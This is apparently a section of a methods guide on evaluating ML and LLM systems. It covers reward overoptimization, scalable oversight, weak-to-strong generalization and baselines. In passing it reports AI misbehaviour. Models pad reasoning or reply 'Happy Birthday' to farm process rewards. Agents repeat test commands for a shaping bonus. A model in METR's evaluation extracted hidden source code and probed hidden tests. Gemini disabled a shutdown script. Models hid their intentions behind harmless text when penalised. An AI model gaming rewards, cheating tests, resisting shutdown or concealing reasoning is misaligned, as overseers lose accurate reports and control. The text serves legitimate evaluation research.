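If true value and error have equal variances, a candidate with a proxy score of s has an expected true value of s/2, and the rest of the score is error. If both variances are 1 and a team picks the best of 10 candidates by proxy score, the winner scores about 2.2 on average, of which 1.1 is true value. If it picks the best of 1,000, the winner scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value. Searching harder still increases the true value, but the proxy score overstates it by a larger amount.

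This reassurance holds only if very large errors are as rare as very large true values. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, as they are when a few candidates find a loophole. Suppose 99 errors in 100 come from the same normal distribution as before, and one in 100 comes from a distribution ten times as wide.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, all errors normal | Expected true value, one error in 100 from the wider distribution |
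|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Up to a score of about 4, the two cases look almost the same. Beyond that, a loophole becomes the more likely explanation, because a true value above 4 occurs about once in 30,000 candidates, while an error above 8 now occurs about once in 500. If the probability of an error falls only as a power of its size, the expected true value falls back to the average as the score keeps rising. A small pilot could therefore show a proxy working well without showing what would happen in a longer search.

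Reinforcement learning is a strong form of selection, and it is worse than this calculation suggests because training makes each rewarded error more likely to recur, whereas the calculation draws candidates at random.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on this kind of overfitting. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

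Later work has tried to find that turning point and delay it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that true performance follows a curve with a single peak when people use a proxy to steer a finished model's outputs. Khalaf and colleagues also propose a way to find the peak, beyond which more optimisation does harm. Other researchers train the reward model alongside the language model, or have the reward model predict a range of rewards for each answer to show its uncertainty. Yang and colleagues note that every added shaping term gives the system something new to exploit, so they recommend designing the shaping and the defences together.

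### Rewards for reasoning steps

There are now clear examples of the rise and fall in language models. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of thought, which gives a reasoning model more feedback than a single reward for the final answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on a public dataset of steps that people had labelled right or wrong, then used it to train mathematical reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

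The usual method adds up the scores of all the steps that follow a decision. Suppose a planning step scores 0.5, a correct solution step 0.3 and a wrong one −0.8. Three planning steps alone earn 1.5, and ten earn 5. Three planning steps followed by four correct solution steps and two wrong ones earn 1.1. The model therefore earns the most by continuing to plan. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models trained on this sum learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem. Training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematical benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before any training.

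Their fix replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. Ten planning steps now get no more reward than three, so padding doesn't help. Training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% it averaged with a reward for correct final answers. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

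The repair delayed exploitation but didn't end it. Around step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and this happened in every run that used the process reward alone. The models had learned to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's design, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows and so gives a harmless remark a high score. The minimum rule probably contributes too, because each further step can lower the result but never raise it. In the invented example, stopping after the plan earns 0.5 and the flawed attempt earns −0.8.

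Adding a reward for the correct answer on a tenth of the problems made training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. The stability matters more than the score, because almost the whole gain came from one set of competition problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by less than a point. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which again selects on a noisy score.

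### Agents that collect step rewards without finishing

Agents that use tools have more ways to exploit a shaping reward, because they can repeat actions that look like work. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward that depends partly on a language model's judgement of whether an agent kept trying to fix a problem and test the result. The agent can get a high score from the model by running the same test command several times without changing anything in between. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool and then guess the answer from memory.

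*Lean4AgenticRL* deals with the repeated commands by adding a rule-based check on every action. The check subtracts 1 from the reward for an action that matches a known trick, such as repeating a command or running one that does nothing, and leaves the reward unchanged for any other action. Because the check never adds reward, it doesn't give the agent a new reward to exploit, but it catches only the tricks that somebody has listed.

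A model can also pick up a style that goes with high rewards and carry it into cases where it does harm. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small programs together with a description that tells other models which function to call. The reward combined a check of whether the program and description matched, the share of test questions that the tool helped answer, and a score from another language model. Between steps 3 and 5, programs split into several helper functions tended to score well. At step 6, the model wrote so many helpers that the function named in the description was often missing. The failure rate on the matching check fell from 34.9% at step 1 to 2.6% at step 5, then rose to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7.

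Tam and colleagues blame the judging model, which rewarded neatly divided code and only halved its score when the named function was missing, although the matching check treated this as a complete failure. This explanation is not fully consistent with their statement that these failed programs never reached the judge. The judge could still have caused the drift by favouring helper functions in general. They recommend logging the failure rate of each rule separately. This did show which rule had broken, but it would not have given an early warning, because the failure rates were near their lowest just before the collapse.

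### When the task score is open to exploitation too

People discovered all these cases by comparing the reward with a trustworthy measure of success. That measure can also fail. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

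On METR's software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure and gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gives over 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

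The cheating METR describes is a reason to check which outcomes a task reward scores as success before relying on that reward to catch exploitation elsewhere. It isn't evidence of overfitting to a shaping reward, because METR doesn't trace it to any particular training reward and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Checking a trained system

The most important precaution is to define the reward twice before training, as Booth and colleagues advise, once as a fixed statement of the problem and once as a setting the designer may adjust to help the algorithm learn. The team should then keep the task reward out of the tuning as far as possible by adjusting the shaping on one group of tasks and reporting the task reward on another, with new random seeds. If a team tries 20 equally good shaping rewards, and task scores have a standard deviation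 of 5 percentage points between runs, the best of the 20 will look about 9 points better than average, but that lead will usually disappear in a fresh run.

During training, the team should plot the shaping reward and the task reward on the same chart. If both rise, the shaping is working so far. If the shaping reward rises while the task reward falls, as in Cheng and colleagues' runs at step 270, the system is exploiting the shaping reward. They could see this only because they logged the share of correct answers even in runs that didn't train on it. This divergence can last a long time. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Few designers seem to compare the two rewards. Only 6 of the 24 in Booth and colleagues' survey plotted the reward they were adjusting, so at most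 6 could have compared it with the task score.

To find out whether the finished system depends on the shaping reward, the team can remove it and continue training with the task reward alone. A copy that keeps the shaping reward for the same number of steps serves as the control. For agents with a bonus for messages, the test has four possible results.

| After the bonus ends | Finished jobs hold steady | Finished jobs fall |
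|---|---|---|
| Messages continue | Messages may now pay for themselves, or they cost so little that nothing discourages them. Blocking the channel tells these apart. | The agents relied on the bonus for something other than the number of messages. |
| Messages fade | The finished system doesn't need the messages, though they may have helped it learn. | The agents probably need the messages, but the task reward is too weak or too rare to maintain them. |

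Retraining from scratch with another algorithm, discount factor or learning rate tests for over-tuning. Each set-up needs runs with and without the shaping, since a new algorithm may be worse at the task, and several seeds, to tell a real change from ordinary variation between runs. Cheng and colleagues tried their combined reward with four ways of estimating how much credit each step deserves. All four performed similarly for the first 150 steps, which is modest evidence against over-tuning. This check does little to detect exploitation, because any algorithm that learns well enough will find the lagoon in CoastRunners.

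Exploitation is easier to prevent if the system is rewarded for intermediate steps only when it completes the task. *OpenReward* (2025) uses this rule to train models that search for evidence before judging an answer, rewarding tool use only if the final judgement is correct. The models searched too much without that condition, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar method for writing code, in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the program.

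The rule has limits. Take the earlier example, where a right answer gets a reward of 1 and each check adds 0.1. If checks count only in right answers, a wrong answer gets 0 however many checks it contains. But suppose a model that checks once is right 90% of the time, and a model that checks 12 times confuses itself so much that it is right only 60% of the time. Their expected rewards are 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 and 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32, so the less accurate model still gets the higher reward. If the team also limits the total bonus to 0.1, the expected rewards become 0.99 and 0.66, and the more accurate model gets the higher one. The rule also gives no reward to a system that never completes the task, so it doesn't help with the problem that shaping was supposed to solve.

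Finally, the team should read transcripts, starting with those in which the shaping reward is high and the task failed, because metrics can't reveal a trick that nobody thought to measure. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process reward, and the run was stable for 360 steps. The model then began to write long, repetitive answers that the automatic check accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five steps of the first such answers. The researchers tried using a repetition detector to mark these answers as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

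A team should not train on the text it reads to check a system. According to Yang and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found that heavy penalties for bad reasoning led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. METR also warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be concerning, because it may have learned to avoid detection.

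## Build tasks that cannot be solved without the capability

Every check so far has relied on a task, which can itself be flawed. If a system can succeed without the capability under test, its success is no evidence that it has the capability. The matrix games with a message channel had this weakness, since both agents could see all the payoffs and had little to learn from a message. A task can also be so hard that even a system with a perfect version of the capability fails. Failing such a task doesn't show that a system lacks the capability, because the cause could be poor planning, too little training or the lack of some other skill the task requires.

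### Four scores

A team can find out where a task lies between these extremes by measuring four scores on it. The values below are invented.

| Score | What the team measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked (B) | The same system with the capability switched off, such as agents whose messages the researchers scramble | 0.30 |
| Best alternative (A) | The best method that doesn't use the capability, given the same computing power, data, tools and tuning effort | 0.45 |
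| System (S) | The system with the capability | 0.60 |
| Oracle (O) | A version that receives the missing information or skill directly | 0.90 |

The blocked and oracle scores describe the task, and here they are 0.60 apart, so the task depends heavily on the capability and a good enough system can do it. Almost any system would pass if the blocked score were 0.85, and almost none would if the oracle score were 0.35.

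The other two scores show how far the system has come. The best alternative is what a team could have without the capability, and the oracle is what it could have with a perfect version. If the system has covered a share g of the distance between them, then

S = A + g · (O − A), and therefore g = (S − A) / (O − A).

With the invented numbers, g = (0.60 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. A system that only matches the alternative gets 0, one that matches the oracle gets 1, and one that does worse than the alternative gets a negative number. If the team measured from the blocked score, it would get (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or one half. That figure includes gains that a method without the capability could also have achieved.

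The share becomes unreliable when the alternative and the oracle have similar scores. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.02. If the gap between them is 0.45, the share of one third has a standard error of about 0.06. If the gap is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.50, so the same share could easily be 0 or 0.8. A team should therefore report the four scores next to the share.

### Splitting the information

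The most direct way to make communication necessary is to give each agent only part of the information the group needs. In Eccles and colleagues' digit task, for example, agents can score at most about 10% with communication blocked, a limit that can be calculated before training.

Silo-Bench splits data between language-model agents in the same way and also tests a single agent with all the data, so we can calculate what share of the gap a team closes. On the hardest tasks, a pair of agents that could exchange messages succeeded 41.0% of the time, and the single agent 80.0%. If a pair without messages would almost never succeed, and no other method does better, the pair with messages closed about half of the gap. The team of fifty never succeeded on these tasks, so it closed none of the gap.

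The single agent can be the oracle or the best alternative, depending on the underlying problem. If two companies aren't allowed to pool their records, nobody can build the single agent in practice, so it is only an oracle that shows what perfect communication would achieve. If the researchers split the data just for the experiment, the single agent is a real option and therefore the best alternative.

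Splitting data between agents doesn't guarantee that each agent needs the others' data. Suppose two agents each hold 200 random whole numbers between 1 and 100 and must report the largest of all 400. At least one of those numbers is 100 in about 98% of cases, so an agent can ignore the messages and answer "100". Running one agent on only its own share of the data would expose this.

### Modelling what others know

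Communicating well also requires some idea of what the listener already knows. The ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others is called *theory of mind*. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces SymmToM, a game meant to require it. Three or four agents move around a grid, and each starts with some of the available information. On each turn, an agent can move one square and speak one piece of information it knows. Agents can see the whole grid but hear only those in neighbouring squares.

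Agents earn rewards for exchanging new information. An agent that has collected every piece can step on its recharge base for a larger reward, but it then forgets what it has learned and starts again. Knowing what each of the others has heard and forgotten helps an agent choose what to say and whom to approach.

Sclar and colleagues compared several kinds of agents trained by reinforcement learning. One had no memory, and another had a general-purpose memory. The mind-modelling agents kept a table of which agent knows which piece and updated it on every turn. For conversations out of earshot, one version assumed that no information had passed, another assumed that the speaker had chosen the most useful piece, and a third estimated probabilities. The oracle saw the correct table, so it didn't need to infer anything. The researchers also wrote a fixed routine by hand, in which agents go to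 the centre of the grid, recite every piece they know in turn until they have them all, visit their recharge bases and return.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of agents, grid size and number of pieces, with nine training runs each. On average, the best mind-modelling agents earned 42% more than agents with general-purpose memory, and the oracle earned 127% more than agents without memory. The table shows the average reward per agent in four of the combinations.

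| Setting | No memory | General memory | Best mind-modelling version | Oracle | Hand-written routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 6 × 6 grid, 3 pieces | 40 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| 4 agents, 12 × 12 grid, 4 pieces | 17 | 32 | 34 | 55 | 59 |
| 4 agents, 6 × 6 grid, 12 pieces | 13 | 16 | 26 | 32 | 74 |
| 3 agents, 12 × 12 grid, 6 pieces | 33 | 24 | 61 | 40 | 58 |

The setting with 3 pieces can't test for theory of mind, because an agent without memory does almost as well as the oracle. With 4 pieces, the mind-modelling agents closed 45% of the gap between the memoryless agents and the oracle. They closed only 9% of the gap between the agents with general memory and the oracle, so most of the apparent benefit came from memory.

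The other two settings show that an oracle isn't always an upper limit. With 12 pieces, the mind-modelling agents closed 63% of the gap to the oracle but only 17% of the gap to the hand-written routine. With 6 pieces, they beat the oracle by 21 points, though their results varied widely between runs. Sclar and colleagues expected that the oracle might fall short in larger settings, because it still has to learn where to go and what to say. A team should therefore take the best score anyone has reached with full information as the upper limit, and should doubt any result that closes more than 100% of the gap.

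The routine also weakens the claim that the game requires theory of mind. It never tracks what the other agents know, yet it beats every mind-modelling version in 9 of the 12 settings, comes close in two and is well behind in one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the routine's designers knew the game and all the agents followed the same routine. An agent playing with strangers couldn't rely on everyone meeting in the centre. The results show that modelling others' knowledge helps this kind of learning agent, but they don't show that an agent with a high reward must be modelling it.

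Sclar and colleagues also set up small tests for particular skills, and two of these show both ways a task can fail. One tests whether an agent can work out what another agent believes about a third. The memoryless agent passed 74% of the time and the oracle 76%, even though a single wrong move means failure. The researchers suspect that the agents used the movements of another agent in the scene as feedback. Another test requires an agent to act on whether it has heard a particular piece of information. The oracle receives this information directly but never passed, so the other agents' failures are little evidence of what they can remember.

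*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind*, a 2026 review of the field, still counts SymmToM among the most interesting approaches. Not all newer benchmarks use its scoring method. *SoMi-ToM* (2025) has agents work together in Minecraft, but it measures theory of mind through multiple-choice questions about what happened.

### Passing a theory-of-mind test without theory of mind

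Psychologists often test children with a short story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that Sally's belief differs from reality.

*ToMBench* (2024) recounts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on such stories, which suggested to some researchers that theory of mind had emerged in language models. Other tests gave contradictory results, and the paper compares the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. *FANToM* (2023) notes that models struggled to reliably reason about beliefs, although worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped.

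A model can answer every false-belief question correctly without tracking anybody's beliefs if it always names the object's original location. If a team adds an equal number of stories in which Sally watches Anne move the marble, that model gets only half the questions right, while a model that tracks beliefs gets them all. Adding these stories lowers the blocked score without making the task harder for a system that has the capability.

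Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that better questions aren't enough. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that agent. People who can predict another agent's behaviour normally use the prediction, so psychologists can test for the literal kind and infer the functional kind. Language models may not use their predictions as consistently.

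Models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The experiment measured *regret*, the reward per round that a player loses compared with the best possible play. Choosing at random has an expected regret of 1. For comparison, the experiment also included a simple learning algorithm that keeps a table of past results and uses no language model.

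| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret if the player had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning algorithm | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner almost perfectly but played no better than chance. The reasoning model played as well as the simple algorithm despite making far worse predictions. Ranking the two models by prediction accuracy would have put the worse player first.

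Riemer and colleagues then ran an oracle test to find out what was missing, telling Llama 3 70B its partner's next move. Its regret was 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed winning as much as possible, still higher than the simple algorithm's 0.08. The model's main weakness was therefore in acting on predictions, and improving the predictions themselves would have helped little.

They also propose a way to check in advance whether a task requires adaptation. A researcher draws two partners at random, finds the best strategy against one, and measures its regret against the other, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the best reply to Rock is Paper. Paper has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, for an average of 1. If one strategy works best against every partner, the average regret is 0, and the task can't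 show whether a system adapts.

By this measure, one condition in their tests on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is uninformative. In this game, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Against a partner that always cooperates or always defects, defecting is the best reply, so a player can ignore its partner. The condition with a partner that copies the player's previous move is more useful. There the reasoning model had a regret of 4.79, compared with 0.25 for the simple algorithm, although the model beat the algorithm with such a partner in another game.

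The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may adapt much better, but the distinction doesn't depend on the models tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* restates it in 2026 as a "knowing-doing gap". Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough when a person only wants advice and makes the decision alone, which is another reason for the claim sheet to state the intended use.

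### Sandwiching

Some capabilities can't be tested by withholding information from an agent, because they concern the people who supervise AI systems. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system that may be better at the task than its supervisors. Researchers can't yet test such supervision directly on systems that surpass every expert.

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a substitute called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group would, without their help. Cotra's example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a lot of medical text but tended to imitate a random internet user when somebody described their symptoms. The question is whether people without medical training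 can get good advice from such a model, with doctors judging the result only at the end.

A commenter on the post worried that this might be too easy, since a team could train the model on expert medical advice. That would improve the model's advice but would not test oversight, because nobody can collect expert answers to questions that no expert can answer. Cotra agreed that the experts have to be completely absent from training.

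Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chatbot and another 100 without it. One group answered specialist exam questions from the benchmark MMLU. The other answered questions from the benchmark QuALITY, each about a short story of some 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was too short to read the whole story, but the chatbot had the text.

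| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participant with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed | 40% | 37% |

The share in the last row uses the model alone as the best alternative and the experts as the oracle. Measured from the participants' unaided scores, it would be 55% and 63%, but part of that gain comes from copying the model. The stricter figures still show that people added something. Participants learned, for example, to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and to ask about each answer option separately after resetting the conversation.

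Both ceilings are uncertain. The 90% for exam questions is a guess at how a committee of experts would score, which nobody had measured. If the true figure were 85%, the share would rise from 40% to 51%. The 93.5% for story questions comes from people who had no time limit.

Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants in each group. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, and those two scored 84% and 89% without help, more than the model. But a talented person working alone therefore did better than the average assisted participant. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusion made it harder to observe cases where the model didn't help.

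Another limitation is that participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could. They probably learned little from this, since their accuracy hardly improved during the experiment, but they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on story questions. A supervisor needs to know when to trust an answer, and the share of the gap closed doesn't measure that.

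Follow-up work has been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that compared structured forms of assistance with simply consulting a model. The second recruited more committed participants and let them check facts online. The structured methods showed no overall advantage in either study. The researchers note that it is hard for a person and a model together to beat a model that is already highly accurate. Of the four scores, the best alternative is now closer to the oracle, which leaves less room to show an effect.

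*Safetywashing* (2024) reports that such experiments have continued to use QuALITY, along with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress only in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct labels and used its predictions, mistakes included, to train a much larger one. A second copy of the larger model trained on correct labels and served as the ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

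PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model).

This is the gap formula with the weak model as the alternative and the ceiling as the oracle. A student that copies its supervisor, including its errors, scores 0.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, recovery was above 40% when the two models were close in size and near zero for the smallest supervisors. Recovery was only about 10% for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to practice because developers use it to train real assistants.

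A company that wants a good classifier has a better alternative than the weak model, because it could use the strong model in some other way. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of the tasks they checked, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correct examples as they did after full training. The strong models already had the ability to do these tasks, and a few examples were enough to bring it out.

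*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares training a strong model on weak labels with training it directly on a small number of correct labels. Its *outperforming ratio* is the error of the directly trained model divided by the error of the model trained on weak labels. If the weak model scores 0.60, the strong model trained on weak labels scores 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.90, the strong model recovers 50% of the gap. But if direct training on the few correct labels gives 0.78, the errors are 0.22 and 0.25, and the ratio is 0.88. A ratio below 1 means that the few correct labels alone gave a better model than the weak labels did.

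Researchers still use the PGR, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), but when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small, the PGR can make a small improvement look large. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a new method raised the PGR on grade-school word problems from 7% to 121%, while accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 81.5%. These figures imply that the weak model scored about 74.8% and the ceiling was about 80.4%, a gap of less than 6 points. On a harder set of problems, where the gap was about 20 points, accuracy rose by 17 points but the PGR rose by only 85 percentage points.

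The formula fails if the weak model beats the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports a weak model scoring 0.894 on ethics questions, against a ceiling of 0.865. A strong model that scored 0.870 would have done worse than its supervisor, but the formula would give it a PGR of 83% because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

### Planted problems

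These designs all create an artificial difficulty, such as a time limit, a deaf agent or a supervisor with too little training. Researchers can also plant a problem inside a model. Suppose a company trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and asks several teams with different kinds of access to find it. Teams that can only chat with the model provide the blocked score. Teams that can also search its training data provide the best alternative, and teams that can also examine its internal activity show what interpretability tools add. An oracle team receives the full record of how the company trained the model, and its result shows whether anyone could identify the goal in the time allowed.

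Some of the models should have no hidden goal, or a team that always reports one will seem to succeed. The design also needs many teams. If 5 of 10 teams succeed with only the training data and 7 of 10 succeed with both the data and the tools, the difference could easily be chance.

Planting the problem gives the researchers a known right answer, which natural cases often lack. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. The company trains it over a short period, usually with consistent examples, so it may leave clearer traces than a tendency that builds up from many sources. It is also simple enough to describe in a sentence. A planted goal can be harder to find, however, if the company trains the model to conceal it more thoroughly than a natural one would be concealed.

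When Burns and colleagues gave supervisors different kinds of artificial errors, strong models generalised better if the errors were hard to imitate. Future models may find human errors easy to imitate because they will have seen so much human behaviour, while today's strong models may never have learned to imitate a smaller model's mistakes. Today's models have read many human answers to the test tasks, which may make their knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down. Both differences would make their experiment easier than the real problem.

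Cotra concedes a larger gap in sandwiching, which doesn't directly address models that behave well during training because they know they are being trained. She hopes that milder forms of this behaviour will appear earlier and that researchers can study them.

A team can test how much the planted cases' lack of realism matters by collecting even a few natural cases whose answers came to light later, such as the false test reports found in the lie detector's logs. If several methods rank in the same order on planted and natural cases, the planted cases are good enough for choosing between methods, even if scores on them are too high. If the order changes, the team should plant the problem in several different ways and see which way reproduces the order from the natural cases.

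## Compare with simpler methods and test on new tasks

The gap formula measures a system against the best alternative, so a team can make almost any system look good by choosing a weak alternative. To avoid this, the team should try the simplest methods before its own and give every method the same computing budget and amount of tuning. It should then score them all on tasks nobody used during development. Gains often shrink under these conditions, and some disappear.

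### Start with the cheapest method

In Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance, a simple change, making the prompt clearer, stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from disabling a shutdown script. The model worked through maths problems in a command-line terminal and ran a command to get each new one. The researchers told it that a shutdown would follow one of these commands, before it had finished all the problems. They wanted to know whether the apparent disobedience had a harmless explanation.

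Methods that examine a model's internals took a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the team began by reading the chain of thought. This suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. The reworded prompt then worked every time, so the team stopped there.

This order can save time even when the simpler method is less likely to work. Suppose reading transcripts takes one day and has a 30% chance of settling a question, while a full analysis of the internals takes 30 days and has a 60% chance. Starting with the transcripts takes 1 + 0.7 × 30 = 22 days on average, and starting with the internals takes 30 + 0.4 × 1 = 30.4 days. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the fastest plan on average is to try them in order of their chance of success divided by the time they take, highest first. Here, reading transcripts should come first even if it had only a 3%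 chance of settling the question.

The model's compliance under the simpler method doesn't prove that it was confused, because a model with a mild preference for finishing its work might also obey a stronger instruction. The team could test this by removing the demand to finish the problems without adding emphasis on the shutdown. A confused model should then stop resisting, while one that prefers to finish might not.

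### Give a single agent the team's budget

A team of language-model agents can beat a single agent just by using more computation. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time. Five copies that never exchange messages, make independent errors and take a majority vote are right 68% of the time. Comparing the five copies with one agent would show an 8-point gain that could be mistaken for a benefit of cooperation. A fair baseline is one agent that uses five times as many tokens, either for a longer chain of thought or for five attempts.

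*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a fixed number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. It uses questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue that require several linked pieces of information. It tests three model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini) and five ways to organise a team of agents, such as debate, working in sequence and splitting the question into subtasks.

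The single agent consistently matched or beat the teams, except when its use of its context, the text it has to work from, became poor enough. The researchers conclude that extra computation and context effects explain many reported gains from teams better than the team structure does. They also reworded the questions to check that the results didn't depend on the phrasing or on memorised answers.

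This fits the argument that dividing work can lose information, because a single agent can see its own earlier reasoning while a team member sees only what the others pass on. Division can still help when one agent can't make good use of all the material. But having too much data for one agent doesn't guarantee that a team will do better. Silo-Bench's largest teams did worse than a single agent that was itself struggling.

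Cooperation does better on tasks that split into separate parts, such as the financial reasoning in Kim and colleagues' comparison. In the multi-hop questions, an agent often needs one fact before it can look for the next, which makes them more like the planning task in that comparison, where teams did worse. Neither result covers tasks where the agents aren't allowed to share their data. Giving each method the same number of tokens also isn't always the right way to compare them. Five agents working in parallel can finish sooner than one agent, so it is better to compare them at equal time when the user needs a fast answer.

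### Sparse autoencoders against plain classifiers

Interpretability researchers have faced the same question about *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that they train on the activations of a language model. The autoencoder turns an activation vector x, a list of a few thousand numbers, into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros. It then rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(xW + b) and x̂ = zW′ + b′.

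Here σ sets small values to zero, and training chooses W, W′, b and b′ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, counts the nonzero entries of z. Each entry is a *feature*, which researchers hope stands for one concept, such as baseball.

For a long time, researchers judged sparse autoencoders mainly by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Google DeepMind's team learned little from this score. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful.

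Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore tested the features on 113 practical yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. A *probe* is a small classifier that answers such a question from a model's activations. For the autoencoder probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers that used the activations directly, and tried ten settings for each method.

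The researchers then asked whether autoencoder probes would improve a practitioner's toolbox. For each task, an imaginary practitioner picks the method with the best score on validation data and receives that method's score on separate test data. Suppose an autoencoder probe beats logistic regression by 0.92 to 0.91 on validation data but loses by 0.89 to 0.90 on test data. Adding the probe to the toolbox then lowers the practitioner's score from 0.90 to 0.89. Picking the method by test score would hide this loss, because adding a method can't lower the best score.

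With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected the features to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The features gave no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions.

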